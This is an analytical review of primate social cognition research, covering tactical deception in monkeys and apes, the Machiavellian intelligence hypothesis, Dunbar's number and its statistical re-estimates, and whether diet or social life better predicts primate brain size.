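Whiten and Byrne included rarity in their definition because companions who know each other soon learn to ignore one that keeps giving false signals. However, *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* explains that frequent false signals can persist when ignoring a true one is dangerous and responding to a false one does little harm. Suppose that fleeing from food loses a monkey 1 unit of benefit, and that ignoring a real predator loses it 100 on average. Fleeing is then worthwhile as long as fewer than 99% of alarms are false. The later definition in Byrne and Whiten's enlarged catalogue, as quoted in *Cooperation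 creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013), does not mention rarity or familiarity.

Low-ranking wild capuchin monkeys give false predator alarms, which scatter the others and let the callers get at the food. Akst (2009), in *Can monkeys mislead*, quotes a primatologist who called the capuchin work one of the only studies to examine tactical deception experimentally. Even so, a monkey might call because it is nervous about feeding near a dominant animal, and get the food by luck.

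### A scream that brings help

The same uncertainty affects the best-known case, in which a young baboon wanted food that an adult was keeping to itself. As Byrne tells it, the youngster screamed, his higher-ranking mother rushed to help him and drove the adult away, and he got the food.

Whiten and Byrne published a detailed record of one such incident, although the rescuer was the group's only adult male. A juvenile approached an adult female who was feeding where the turf was loose. He screamed, although she had not threatened him. The male ran towards them, she retreated, and the juvenile fed. The same thing happened two minutes later, and again five minutes after that, when the male chased the female for 20 metres and lunged as if to bite her. They had three records of this juvenile in all.

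On the most generous reading, the juvenile wanted his rescuer to believe that the adult had attacked him. Two details support this. In all three records, he screamed only when possible helpers were nearby but out of sight, so they could not see that nothing had happened. He also waited to feed until the adult had gone, which kept the supposed attack plausible.

Byrne himself thinks that learning from a coincidence can explain most such cases. Perhaps the youngster once had a real fright near a feeding adult and screamed. Help came, the adult left, and he was alone with the food. If he learns fast, he needs only a few experiences like this to start screaming whenever an adult has food he wants. Learning can even explain his timing. Helpers who could see that nobody was attacking him would probably not have come, so he would have learned not to scream in front of them.

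In a commentary published with Whiten and Byrne's article, the sociologist John Baldwin criticised them for paying too little attention to learning through reward and punishment. If an animal accidentally deceives a companion and so gets food or escapes a beating, it becomes more likely to do the same again. It may then try the trick in other settings and refine it over the years. Baldwin wanted researchers to record each animal's history of rewards and punishments before they concluded that learning was not enough to explain its behaviour, though he didn't claim that learning explained every case.

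The philosopher Bennett (1988), in *Thoughts about Thoughts*, explained what it would take to show that an animal was thinking about another's mind. The young baboon would need to believe that his scream will make his mother think he is under attack, and that she will chase the adult if she thinks so. But he could act the same way if he believed only that she chases the adult when he screams. If he could have learned this link between his behaviour and hers from past experience, he need not have been thinking about her mind. Bennett concluded that most of the anecdotes were weak evidence that the animals thought about minds.

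The ethologist Hans Kummer reported a harder case. A female hamadryas baboon took 20 minutes to shift about two metres, while seated, to a place behind a rock half a metre high. There she groomed a young male, which the leader of her unit would often not have tolerated. From where he lay, the leader could see her back and the top of her head, but not her arms or the young male. Whiten and Byrne thought that she had adjusted her position to what the leader could see. Bennett replied that she might have had only a physical notion of a line of sight, just as a hunting animal can stay downwind of its prey without thinking about what the prey knows.

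Whiten and Byrne had an argument for the richer interpretation. An animal may respond correctly to a companion's attention whether the companion turns its eyes, its head or its whole body. It could use a separate rule for every combination, but a single idea, that the companion is attending to something, would be simpler. This is a reasonable test, but observers had seldom recorded enough variation to apply it.

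A female olive baboon watched by Shirley Strum comes closer than most to showing intentional deception. She groomed a male who had caught an antelope until he lolled back, then snatched the carcass and ran. When he made another kill, he kept a hand on the meat while she groomed him. She stopped grooming and chased his favourite female, and when he eventually went to defend that female, she doubled back and took the meat. Bennett argued that the best sign of intention is an animal reaching the same result by different means, as this baboon did. Her behaviour is good evidence that she intended to get the meat, but much weaker evidence that she had any idea of what the male believed.

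### From anecdotes to deception rates

Most researchers had seen too few cases of deception to publish, so Byrne and Whiten sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists. The replies and the few published examples gave them 75 records, which they sorted into thirteen types, including hiding something from a rival, distracting a rival, putting on a false appearance, and getting a third animal to deal with the rival. De Waal contributed the case of a chimpanzee who hurt his hand in a fight and, for nearly a week afterwards, limped only when his opponent could see him.

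A simple count of records could not show which primates deceive most. Of the researchers who received the questionnaire, 59 studied baboons, macaques and their close relatives, 12 studied chimpanzees, and only 7 studied lemurs and similar primates. The records included all thirteen types for the baboon and macaque group, nine for chimpanzees, two for gorillas and none for lemurs, though only three lemur researchers had replied.

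Byrne and Whiten (1992) corrected for this in *Cognitive Evolution in Primates*, using a larger catalogue and adjusting for how much researchers had studied each group. For example, a group that accounted for 10% of the research but 25% of the deception records would have a rate two and a half times what its share of the research would predict. After the adjustment, baboons and especially chimpanzees still had disproportionately high rates, and lemurs and their relatives still had no records. Byrne and Whiten attributed the changes they inferred in primate social evolution more to life on the savannah and a larger neocortex than to any particular social structure, which is surprising support for a hypothesis about social life. Their correction also may not account for savannah baboons being much easier to watch than monkeys in treetops.

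Twelve years later, *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (Byrne and Corp, 2004) compared deception rates with brain measurements. The sample was 18 species from all the major branches of the primates, according to National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys*. Species with a larger neocortex deceived more often, after correction for how much each species had been studied. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain had a significant effect.

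The University of St Andrews' press release *Monkeying around* (2004) presented this as the first evidence that a larger brain directly benefits social skill. Byrne explained in it that an animal must learn quickly about many companions to deceive them successfully, which depends mainly on the neocortex. The result fits that explanation, but it would look much the same if the neocortex had grown because food was hard to find, and clever animals then also used it to deceive their companions.

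The lack of a group size effect doesn't refute a social origin. If larger groups select for a larger neocortex, and a larger neocortex makes deception possible, group size may add nothing to the prediction once neocortex size is in the analysis. But the result does leave Byrne and Corp without direct evidence that living with more companions leads to more deception.

The link with the neocortex may not be robust either. McNally and Jackson repeated the comparison with newer records and 24 species. They suggest, from a theoretical model, that cooperation creates opportunities for cheats. They scored each species' cooperation from 0 to 3, with a point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young. More cooperative species had higher deception rates, but neocortex size, whether measured by volume or neocortex ratio, no longer had a significant effect.

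This does not show that the neocortex is irrelevant, because the data are compatible with a large effect as well as with none. For free-ranging animals, McNally and Jackson estimated the effect of the neocortex ratio at 0.83, compared with 0.96 for each extra point of cooperativeness. The neocortex estimate had a standard error of 0.63, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 2.1. The cooperation score is also crude, since a species gets the same point for sharing food once as for sharing it every day.

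### What the anecdotes can support

All of these analyses depend on the same kind of evidence, and Whiten and Byrne wrote that no single observation can establish that a species is capable of intentional deception. The relevant details can be as fine as where three animals are looking from one moment to the next, and any one incident may be a coincidence. They were more confident when independent observers described the same trick, as several had.

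Whiten and Byrne also saw that people tend to report the occasions when a trick seemed to work and forget the rest. A low-ranking gorilla once built six nests in about 40 minutes, each a little closer to an infant that interested her, until she was sitting beside its mother. This looks cunning, but it would be weaker evidence of a trick if she usually built six nests. Whiten and Byrne suggested working out how often an act happens anyway. If a female baboon grooms a particular male's chin in only one minute out of 1,000, she is unlikely to be doing it by chance just when he has meat she wants.

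Even this calculation is too generous if observers pick out the striking moments afterwards. Someone who watches males holding meat for 3,000 minutes should expect about three such coincidences. To judge the cases in the catalogue, researchers would need to know how many uneventful minutes the observers had watched.

Observers' expectations are a more serious problem for comparisons between species. Whiten and Byrne wondered whether chimpanzee research attracts scientists who are keen to find cleverness. If people who study large-brained species are quicker to see a trick in an ambiguous act, their reports will show a correlation between brain size and deception even if none exists in the animals' behavior. Adjusting for hours of observation or number of published papers doesn't correct for this. McNally and Jackson therefore described their comparison as initial support for their hypothesis,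 not an authoritative test.

The records are good evidence that many monkeys and apes behave in ways that mislead their companions, and they helped researchers decide which behaviours to study in experiments. They cannot show what the animals were thinking, and they are an unreliable basis for ranking species.

### Could simple rules be enough?

Louise Barrett, Peter Henzi and Drew Rendall raised a broader objection in 2007. They argued that people are wrong to infer from a complicated social outcome that each animal involved did complicated thinking. Their objection draws on embodied cognition, the view that much intelligent behaviour comes from how a body interacts with its surroundings, so the brain does not have to store and calculate everything. For instance, a baboon may not need a mental record of its group's friendships if it can see the friends sitting together.

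Some evidence from wild monkeys supports them. Hopper and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Strandburg-Peshkin and colleagues, who concluded that baboons' collective decisions about where to go can emerge from simple rules, even in a society with a strict hierarchy.

They also describe an experiment in which Borgeaud and Bshary tested whether wild vervet monkeys in South Africa expect favours in return for grooming. They trained the monkeys to get food from personal boxes, which the experimenters opened by remote control when the right animal approached. Then they put the boxes of two females close together, so that the higher-ranking one could easily take over both. A female who expected tolerance in return for grooming should have been more willing to approach if she had recently groomed the other. The monkeys paid some attention to who else was nearby, but Borgeaud and Bshary found no evidence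 that recent grooming influenced the monkeys' decisions. Vervets may still return favours over longer periods.

Byrne has a good reply, because by 2018 his version of the hypothesis required very little calculation. An animal has to recognise its companions as individuals and remember their ranks, their friendships and who has helped whom. It needs this information even to follow simple rules. For example, a monkey can follow the rule "support your mother's allies" only if it knows who those allies are.

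Monkeys also cannot always see such facts in the scene in front of them. When researchers play them sequences of recorded calls that imitate a quarrel between other group members, their reactions show that they know a good deal about their companions' relationships, even though they only hear the calls. Byrne argues that such knowledge, together with fast learning, is enough for most of the social complexity seen in animals, and that differences between species in perception, learning and memory match the demands of living with familiar individuals.

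This answers the objection by making a weaker claim. Memory and fast learning fall far short of the creative reasoning Humphrey wanted to explain. They are also useful for finding fruit, so a species having plenty of both does not show that they evolved for social life.

### Apes, crows and Byrne's reassessment

Mentalizing, or theory of mind, is a stronger candidate for a specifically social achievement. It means representing what another individual sees, wants or believes. Krupenye and Call (2020) note that researchers have spent forty years trying to find out whether only humans can do this, and their review suggests that some other species share core parts of human social cognition. By 2018 Byrne thought that researchers were coming to accept the evidence for mentalizing in all the great apes, in some members of the crow and parrot families, and possibly in toothed whales and elephants.

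Byrne found that mentalizing is not most common in species with large, stable groups, although it should be if living with many companions drove its evolution. Several monkey species live in larger groups than any ape. Among birds, the largest lasting association is usually a breeding pair, and crows and parrots do not live in particularly large groups. The few birds that do often raise their young cooperatively, and these cooperative breeders seem to have smaller brains. Fedorova, Evans and Byrne compared 61 woodpecker species and found that group-living species had smaller brains for their body size than solitary ones.

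Group size may be a poor measure of how difficult social life is. In a fission-fusion society, members keep splitting into smaller parties and meeting again, so an animal has to keep track of companions it has not seen for some time. Chimpanzees, elephants and dolphins live like this and have little else obvious in common. But spider monkeys also live like this, and they have shown no sign of mentalizing. Gorillas usually live in cohesive groups, yet they seem as capable as other great apes. Byrne also warns against adjusting a hypothesis after seeing the data. If mentalizing had turned up mainly in cohesive groups, someone could have argued just as plausibly that animals benefit most from reading minds when they are always together.

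Later comparisons among macaques and among lemurs give a mixed picture. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* found that macaque species with very different social styles differed in temperament but little in theory of mind. But MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, compared six species and found better social cognition in those with larger groups. Group size could therefore matter among lemurs even if it does not explain why apes differ from monkeys.

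Byrne thinks technical skill sets great apes apart from monkeys. Apes can learn long, multi-stage procedures such as the gorillas' leaf preparation. Some members of the crow family are also good with tools and mechanical puzzles. Byrne suggests that apes learn such procedures by breaking a companion's actions down into parts and noticing how the parts fit together. The same ability would help them follow what others are doing in social situations. On this account, apes can pass nonverbal tests of mentalizing by understanding how behaviour is organised and what it leads to, without the full human grasp of belief. In *Primate social cognition*, Byrne and Bates had gone somewhat further, citing evidence that great apes recognise the mental basis of manipulative tactics and understand intentions better than monkeys do.

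The technical explanation also has difficulties. The captive gorillas with nettles suggest that apes may not need to analyse one another's actions to acquire such skills. Some capuchins use tools, but Byrne does not list them as mentalizers. There are also few independent cases, since the great apes may have inherited both technical skill and mentalizing from one ancestor, and the birds add only a few more.

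Byrne nevertheless gave up the idea that Machiavellian intelligence could completely explain why some animals are more intelligent than others. His reasons were that learning and problem-solving vary even among animals with hardly any social life, and that the differences between monkeys and apes are not the ones the hypothesis predicts. He did not dismiss social life as unimportant, because nobody had shown that living for years among rivals and partners who know one another is easy. Researchers lacked a way to compare its difficulty with that of other problems. Byrne guessed that the most useful advance would be a reliable measure of how much thinking a problem requires that works equally well for winning an ally and getting at food.

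## What did Dunbar add, and how sound is Dunbar's number?

While Byrne and Whiten focused on how a monkey outwits its companions, Dunbar asked how large groups of monkeys stay together, since many mammals that gather in large numbers form herds that soon break up. His answer links predators to the neocortex, and from it he predicted that a natural human community should have about 150 members. This prediction, known as Dunbar's number, is a much bolder claim than the link between brain size and group size in other primates, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

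### From predators to the neocortex

Dunbar set out the argument at length in *Structural and Cognitive Mechanisms of Group Cohesion in Primates*, which drew a series of commentaries in November 2025. An animal in open country, with few trees to climb, is safer among many companions. Antelope can bunch together when a predator appears and drift apart afterwards, but one that has already left the herd will face the next predator alone. Most primates avoid that risk by living in the same group all the time.

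Living permanently at close quarters is stressful, and Dunbar thinks the worst effect is reduced female fertility. Stress makes the body release endorphins, its own painkillers, and if the stress lasts, the endorphins suppress the hormones that trigger ovulation. As the number of females in a group rises, each has fewer young, even when there is plenty of food. In mammals with simple societies, this "infertility trap" limits groups to about five adult females, which in primates would mean 15 to 20 animals altogether.

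Groups also split up because their members differ in size. Small animals fill their stomachs sooner and want to rest while large ones are still feeding, and long-legged animals leave the others behind. Unless each animal sometimes stops eating because the others have stopped, the group will scatter within a day.

Primates deal with the stress by grooming. Light strokes at about three centimetres a second stimulate special nerve fibres in the skin, releasing endorphins that help the groomed animal bond with its partner. Grooming also gives each animal a few allies who protect it from harassment. But it takes time, and an animal can groom only one partner at a time. In a large group, an animal has to get along with many others that it never grooms. It needs to know who their allies are, judge what they are about to do, and hold back from quarrels that might split the group. Finally, Dunbar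 argues that the neocortex limits how many relationships an animal can manage in this way.

Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, explained that whether group size determines neocortex size or the reverse depends on the timescale. Group size shapes the neocortex over many generations, but a living animal has the neocortex it was born with, which limits the size of group it can live in. He therefore thought he could estimate a species' group size from the size of its neocortex.

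On Dunbar's account, group living solves an ecological problem, and a large brain helps make group living work. Alliances make the group bearable, so that its members can go on sharing its protection. Alliances matter to Byrne and Whiten too, but mainly because they help an animal win against others in its group. Dunbar cites a comparison by Cowl and Shultz, who found less conflict between pairs of females in species with larger groups, after allowing for neocortex size. This fits his account better than the idea that a larger group simply means more rivals to outwit, which might lead us to expect more fighting. The finding isn't decisive, because any two females may meet less often in a large group, and an animal good at outwitting rivals also avoids fights it would lose.

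### The 1992 comparison

The main evidence for the last step comes from Dunbar's 1992 paper, *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates*. He compared neocortex size with group size and several ecological variables, using brain measurements from 36 genera (sets of closely related species). Across these genera, the neocortex ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in average group size. Group size rose with relative neocortex size but the ecological variables did not, which he took as evidence for the social theories. Later tests of diet against social life have given conflicting results.

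Dunbar used the average group size, even though he was looking for an upper limit, because a primate group cannot easily shed a few members at a time. It has to grow until it can split into two groups that are each large enough to be safe. The largest groups on record are therefore often close to breaking up, and he thought the average was a better guide to the group size the animals can maintain. This is reasonable, but it means his equation predicts a typical group size, not a maximum.

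### Extrapolating to humans

Dunbar's equation, with N for average group size and C for the neocortex ratio, is:

log₁₀ N = 0.093 + 3.389 × log₁₀ C

The human brain in his data had a volume of 1,251.8 cubic centimetres, including 1,006.5 of neocortex. That leaves 245.3 for the rest of the brain, so C is about 4.1. The logarithm of 4.1 is 0.613. Multiplying by 3.389 gives 2.077, adding 0.093 gives 2.170, and 10 to the power of 2.170 is about 148. Dunbar put the 95% confidence limits at 100 and 231. With other measures of brain size, his predictions ranged from 108 to 249.

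The equation can also be written as N = 1.24 × C^3.389. Because the exponent is so high, a neocortex ratio 10% larger predicts a group 38% larger. Small errors in the exponent also matter, because the human ratio is higher than that of any other primate. For example, two lines could both predict a group of 13 at a ratio of 2, one with an exponent of 3.0 and the other with 3.8. At a ratio of 2.5, they predict groups of 25 and 30, and researchers might not be able to tell them apart using data on monkeys. At the human ratio, they predict groups of 112 and 199.

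Dunbar acknowledged that chimpanzees are the only apes that live in groups of the size the equation predicts. He considered this unimportant for his argument about humans, but humans are apes, so the equation's poor fit to other apes is a reason to doubt that it applies to humans.

Dunbar then looked for real human groups of about 150. Hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers live in groups within groups, and he found three typical sizes in the ethnographic records: camps averaging 38 people, tribes averaging 1,155, and villages or clans in between. In the nine societies with accurate counts, the middle groups averaged 148.4 people and ranged from 90 to 221.5. Some of these clans gather only once a year, for rituals. He also pointed to the Hutterites, a religious farming people in North America who split a community when it reaches about 150 because peer pressure no longer keeps order in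 a larger one. Companies in modern armies usually have 100 to 200 soldiers. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* adds sources such as Christmas card lists, phone records and wedding guests. Average network sizes across these sources range from 78 to 250, with an overall mean of about 154.

The close match between 147.8 and 148.4 is easier to get than it looks. Dunbar believes that human groups form layers, each about three times as large as the one inside it. His limits of 100 and 231 differ by a factor of 2.3. If a society's layers were spaced like this but started at a random size, one of them would fall between those limits about 76% of the time (ln 2.3 / ln 3). Such chance doesn't explain why the middle layer averages close to 150 across nine societies, but nine is a small sample, and his separate average for nomadic hunter-gatherers came from only four. The modern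 examples also count very different kinds of group, such as a soldier's company and the people who send someone Christmas cards.

Dunbar's theory of language also depends on the human number. In monkeys and apes that live in stable groups, he found that the percentage of the day spent grooming was about 0.287N − 0.772, where N is the group size. For a group of 148, that comes to 42% of the day, but about 20% seems to be the most a primate can spend. He proposed that speech evolved as a more time-efficient kind of grooming, because people can talk while they work and can talk to several listeners at once. But if the natural human group had 69 members, one of the later estimates, the same equation would give 19% of the day. People could just about have managed that much grooming by hand, so this argument for language works only if the number is well above 69.

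### The re-estimates and Dunbar's reply

Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, repeated the 1992 calculation with more recent data and accounted for shared descent. They estimated a human group size of 22, with a 95% prediction interval from 0.000001 to 309,856,548, and concluded that the original figure of 150 was meaningless. But an interval that wide is itself suspicious, because known primate groups range from one animal to several hundred. A model that allows for a human group of 300 million must be very poorly constrained. The result is good evidence that this calculation fails, but not that 22 is a better estimate than 150.

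Two years later, the same researchers made a more careful attempt. Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, used larger datasets and two statistical methods that allow for shared descent. Their main estimates were:

| Method | Brain measure | Species | Estimate for humans | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Neocortex, with the rest of the brain as a separate variable | 71 | 69 | 4 to 292 |
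| Bayesian | Neocortex ratio | 71 | 109 | 5 to 520 |
| Bayesian | Brain weight, with body weight as a separate variable | 142 | 80 | 4 to 330 |
| Generalized least squares | Neocortex, with the rest of the brain as a separate variable | 71 | 16 | 2 to 128 |
| Generalized least squares | Neocortex ratio | 71 | 42 | 5 to 336 |
| Generalized least squares | Brain weight, with body weight as a separate variable | 142 | 24 | 3 to 176 |

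They preferred the model that gives 69. One supplementary analysis gave 134, quite close to Dunbar's figure, but its interval ran from 7 to 583. They also pointed out that all these figures, like the original 150, are averages, so an upper limit would have to come from the top of the interval, which in most cases is far above 150. They mentioned that the Swedish tax authority had reorganised its offices to stay within the 150-person limit, apparently without allowing for its staff's friends and family outside work.

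Dunbar (2021), in *Robin Dunbar Explains Why His ‘Number’ Still Counts*, replied that his critics had made an elementary statistical mistake. Ordinary least squares minimises only the errors in group size and treats the brain measurements as exact, so any errors in those measurements make the fitted line too flat. Dunbar prefers reduced major axis regression, which allows for error in both. He reports that, for the same data, least squares predicts a human group of 71 and his method predicts 158. He added that primates fall into four grades, so fitting a single line to all of them flattens it further, and that his number covers meaningful relationships, not mere acquaintances.

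Dunbar is right that measurement error flattens a least-squares line. But the slope of a reduced major axis line is the least-squares slope divided by the correlation, so the gap between the two slopes widens as the correlation weakens. The reduced major axis line is 14% steeper with the correlation of 0.87 in his original data, and would be twice as steep with a correlation of 0.5. That makes it doubtful for prediction. Least squares is a reasonable choice here because it minimises errors in the quantity being predicted. This holds even when brain measurements are imperfect, provided the human brain is measured about as well as the others. In any case, the figure more than doubles depending on the line chosen, so it is not secure. Dunbar's reply also does not narrow the intervals, whose width is the main objection.

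The anthropologists Weston, De Ruiter and Lyon, in *Dunbar's Number*, raised a more basic doubt about whether neocortex size determines human group size at all. In a passage that Lindenfors and colleagues quote, they object that Dunbar ignores the cultural practices and social structures that people develop to make up for any limits of the brain. Dunbar himself accepts that institutions allowed people to live in much larger settlements, so the dispute is over whether a smaller natural unit survives inside them. Counting people's relationships can help settle this, but extrapolating from primate data cannot, because the data are compatible with almost any human group size from a handful to several hundred.

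### How strong is the link in other primates?

The equation could describe a real pattern in monkeys even if it is useless for humans. In 2024 Dunbar called the relationship between group size and neocortex size "extremely robust". But Lindenfors and colleagues report that several studies have found the correlation again, some have found it only for the number of females in a group, and others have found no significant relationship. Most of these studies used the same brain measurements, so they provide much less independent support than studies with separate measurements would.

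Still, the strongest critics of the human number have found some of the better evidence for the primate pattern. In the 2019 study by Wartel and colleagues, species with more females per group had a larger neocortex for their body weight in every model that included the number of females. This fits Dunbar's account quite well, since he thinks the main harm of crowding is to female fertility. Kudo and Dunbar, in *Neocortex size and social network size in primates*, also found that grooming cliques are larger in species with a larger relative neocortex size. Clique size is closer to the proposed mechanism than group size is.

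Dunbar also cites brain scans of people and macaques in which individuals with more social contacts tend to have a larger default mode network, a set of connected brain regions involved in thinking about others. But a correlation between individuals can't show why species differ, and a busy social life might itself enlarge those regions. Group size and neocortex size are probably linked in primates, at least for females, but the strength and cause of the link are much less certain than Dunbar suggests.

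### Grooming chains and glass ceilings

Dunbar's recent work tries to show how animals hold large groups together. For his article on group cohesion, he gathered grooming records for 953 adults in 92 groups from 20 genera. He counted each animal's regular partners, then traced its grooming chain, which includes those partners, their partners, and so on. The genera fell into two sets, thirteen with an average group size of about 15 and seven with an average of about 36.

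In the small groups, nearly all the females usually belonged to one chain. Such a group will stay together if each animal keeps track of its own partners, so no animal has to track the whole group. In the large groups, the females were typically split between two chains, and the gap between them was a natural place for the group to divide. Genera with large groups spent more time grooming, but mainly with existing partners, which does little to join the two chains. Dunbar concluded that grooming chains alone can hold together about 25 animals. In larger groups, he thinks animals need more grooming, and eventually better social cognition, to get along with those outside their own chain.

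He tested the last idea by comparing the two sets of genera on four measures. The genera with large groups had a higher neocortex ratio and did better on tests of executive function, the control of attention and action. They also scored higher on self-control and mentalizing, but not significantly. When Dunbar combined the four results, the overall difference was highly significant. But his method for combining them is valid only if the tests are independent. His own analysis shows that the neocortex ratio, executive function and self-control are correlated, so he was partly counting the same evidence several times. The three behavioural comparisons also involved at most ten genera.

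Dunbar argues that these abilities increase in steps. He combined the neocortex ratio, executive function and self-control into one score and found jumps at group sizes of about 15 to 20 and about 40. He calls these limits "glass ceilings" and the levels between them socio-cognitive grades. A species can stay below a ceiling, evolve the abilities needed to pass it, or live in a larger but more disorderly group. In *What relative neocortex size tells us about social evolution*, Dunbar (2025) reports that the neocortex grew in three waves that match steps in group size. The steps in ability are harder to accept, because only eight genera had all three measures, and a stepped pattern is easy to fit to so few points.

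The grades also leave much room for interpretation. Squirrel monkeys live in large groups but have smaller brains than the hypothesis predicts, which Dunbar explains by calling their groups chaotic. He may be right, as field researchers have had trouble making sense of these groups. But if any large group with small-brained members can count as disorderly, the hypothesis needs a measure of order that does not depend on brain size. Gelada monkeys, which live in harems that join to form larger clans, are another difficult case. Dunbar first classed them with the small groups, based on the size of their harems. For the grooming comparison, he classed them with the large groups because the size of their clans fitted the overall pattern better.

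Dunbar did not correct these analyses for shared descent either. One of his reasons is that group size depends on the habitat and isn't inherited like a gene. But the correction is needed if related species depart from the trend in similar ways, which they can do even if group size is flexible. He also says that the correction has never changed a result in primates. Wartel and colleagues applied it and got a slope significantly different from his original one, but they also used different data, so their result doesn't show whether the correction changed the slope.

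Several commentators questioned Dunbar's focus on cognition. Papadopoulos, Andrews and Michlich (2025), in *Removing the glass ceilings*, challenged the assumptions that large stable groups are always beneficial, that grooming is a measure of cohesion, and that a lack of ability is the main limit on group size. A species may live in small groups because they suit it, rather than because it can't manage larger ones. Kaufmann, Brooks and colleagues (2025), in *What Holds Groups Together*, argued that Dunbar relies too heavily on bonds between pairs. Raising young together or facing a hostile neighbouring group can commit animals to the group as a whole.

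Sueur and Deneubourg (2025), in *Beyond individual selection*, stressed self-organisation, in which a group's structure arises from many local interactions without any animal keeping track of the whole. They mention macaques that became more tolerant of one another after a hurricane, when they had to share the remaining shade. This change was too rapid for larger brains to have evolved, but brains could still set an outer limit. Hobaiter and Dominy (2025) suggested testing the account by comparing populations of the same species. This would be a useful check because their brains should be much alike, while predation risk, food supply and group size can all vary. Dunbar (2025) replied in *Unpacking social complexity*, attributing some of the criticism to misunderstandings, mainly of the social brain hypothesis, and proposing further projects.

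### Brains that lag behind bodies

In July 2026 Dunbar returned to an old idea that when a species evolves a larger body, its brain may take time to catch up. In 1999 Deaner and Nunn looked for this lag by comparing pairs of related species. If the lag exists, the larger species in a pair should have a small brain for its body when the two separated recently, but not when they separated long ago. They did not find this pattern. Dunbar did, using newer genetic estimates of when the species separated, but time since separation explained only about 20% of the variation in relative brain size.

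Dunbar then sorted the pairs into five grades and found a much closer fit within them. In the two grades made up mostly of close relatives, brains reached the size expected for their bodies after about 2 million and 8.6 million years, and then grew beyond it. The closer fit is not strong evidence for the grades, because he sorted the pairs by their distance from a sloping line, which produces bands of points parallel to that line even if the points are scattered at random. The modest result from the undivided data is more trustworthy.

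Dunbar also found that the species with the larger brain for its body tended to live in larger groups. Deaner and Nunn had not found this link using older figures for group size. From a further analysis, Dunbar concluded that group size drives brain size, and that a larger brain then favours a larger body, which needs less energy for its weight. But correlations among living species are weak evidence of which change came first. Dunbar's order is also hard to reconcile with a lag in which the body grows first, since selection can't enlarge a body in preparation for a brain that has yet to evolve. A possible explanation is that a large body is itself a defence against predators, as Dunbar suggested. Some species may have grown larger for safety, and later used the energy they saved to support larger brains and larger groups.

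Dunbar uses human ancestors as a test case. The australopithecines, early relatives of humans with bodies about the size of a chimpanzee's, had brains that fit the pattern for other primates. After the genus *Homo* appeared about 2.5 million years ago, brains grew much faster than bodies. Dunbar links this to more open and dangerous country, where larger groups would have been safer, and to a diet with more meat from about 2 million years ago. However, the fossils show when the brain grew but not how many individuals lived together, and they fit an explanation based on hunting and richer food about as well as one based on larger groups.

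## Does primate brain size follow social life or diet?

In 1980, Clutton-Brock and Harvey compared at most 30 species and linked larger brains to diet and to home range, the area over which an animal travels. In 1992, Dunbar found that primates with a high neocortex ratio lived in larger groups but did not eat more fruit. Over the next 25 years, social measures predicted brain size in most comparisons, while diet did so in only some, according to a list of studies in Grabowski and colleagues. In 2017, two larger comparisons favoured diet and other ecological measures.

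### Fruit-eaters and leaf-eaters

DeCasien took up the question as a doctoral student after noticing that two studies of mating systems contradicted each other. *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien's account of the work, explains that one study found the largest brains in monogamous species, while the other found them in species where several males and several females mate within a group. Researchers presented both results as support for the social brain hypothesis, which could fit either one because the field had not agreed in advance which mating system was the most complex.

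In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) compared endocranial volume, the space inside the skull, across more than 140 primate species, correcting for body size and shared ancestry. Fruit-eating species had larger brains than leaf-eating ones. Group size, social system and mating system did not predict brain size.

DeCasien offered two explanations for the difference: fruit takes more thought to find and open than leaves do, and it provides more energy for a large brain. The first competes with the social brain hypothesis, but the second is compatible with it, because social life could still have made the larger brain useful.

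The other 2017 study, by Powell, Isler and Barton, covered 99 species and linked brain size to home range, diet and whether a species is active by day or night. Wartel and colleagues quote its warning that the results changed when Powell and colleagues used behavioural and ecological data from a different source, even though they kept the species, brain data and statistical method the same.

Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, compared 83 species and found some evidence for both the social and the dietary explanations. They ranked their models by a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra variables. The best purely ecological model clearly beat the best purely social one. The best model overall included group size, the number of types of food a species eats, its lifespan, and the lengths of pregnancy and suckling. In that model, doubling group size predicts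 a brain about 3% larger. The evidence for diet is firmer, because a model without group size scored almost as well, whereas all the top models included the number of food types.

The best model of neocortex size in Chambers and colleagues' study also included no social variable. This result is hard to interpret because the published coefficients include none for body size or the size of the rest of the brain, so a species could have a large neocortex in this analysis simply because it is a large animal.

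Whole-brain size may be too crude a measure. According to the mosaic view of brain evolution, selection can enlarge some regions without enlarging others. In 2019 two members of DeCasien's team compared 33 regions, using data from 17 to 58 species for each. Diet predicted the relative size of the neocortex at least as well as social measures did. Visual areas were larger in daytime species with richer diets or larger groups. Vision takes up about half of the primate neocortex, so a large neocortex may partly reflect a need to pick out ripe fruit, or to read faces and gestures. This makes a correlation with neocortex size weaker evidence about reasoning.

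The same study found that the hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, tended to be larger in species with poorer diets. This is surprising, because an animal that has to remember fruit trees might be expected to have a large one. Grabowski and colleagues list another 2019 study, by Todorov and colleagues, that linked the hippocampus to group size and home range but not to diet. They also point out that studies of separate brain regions usually have small samples.

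*Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging* also argues for measuring regions with known functions. It describes earlier work on 29 brain scans from five species, in which the distance an animal travels each day had about ten times the weight of group size. Five species are too few for a general conclusion, but the approach could reveal effects that whole-brain measurements would hide.

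### Why the answers keep changing

The main comparisons since 2017 all corrected for body size and shared descent, but they reached different answers:

| Comparison | Species | Brain measure | What predicted brain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCasien and colleagues | More than 140 | Endocranial volume | Diet, but no social measure |
| Powell and colleagues | 99 | Endocranial volume | Home range, diet and activity by day or night |
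| Wartel and colleagues | 40 | Whole brain and neocortex | Different variables for each brain measure and model |
| Chambers and colleagues | 83 | Endocranial volume | Diet breadth, life history and, less clearly, group size |
| Grabowski and colleagues | 128 | Endocranial volume | Leaf-eating and mating system, with a small negative effect of group size |

Grabowski and colleagues used a model of gradual adaptation. The others used the more common form of phylogenetic generalized least squares.

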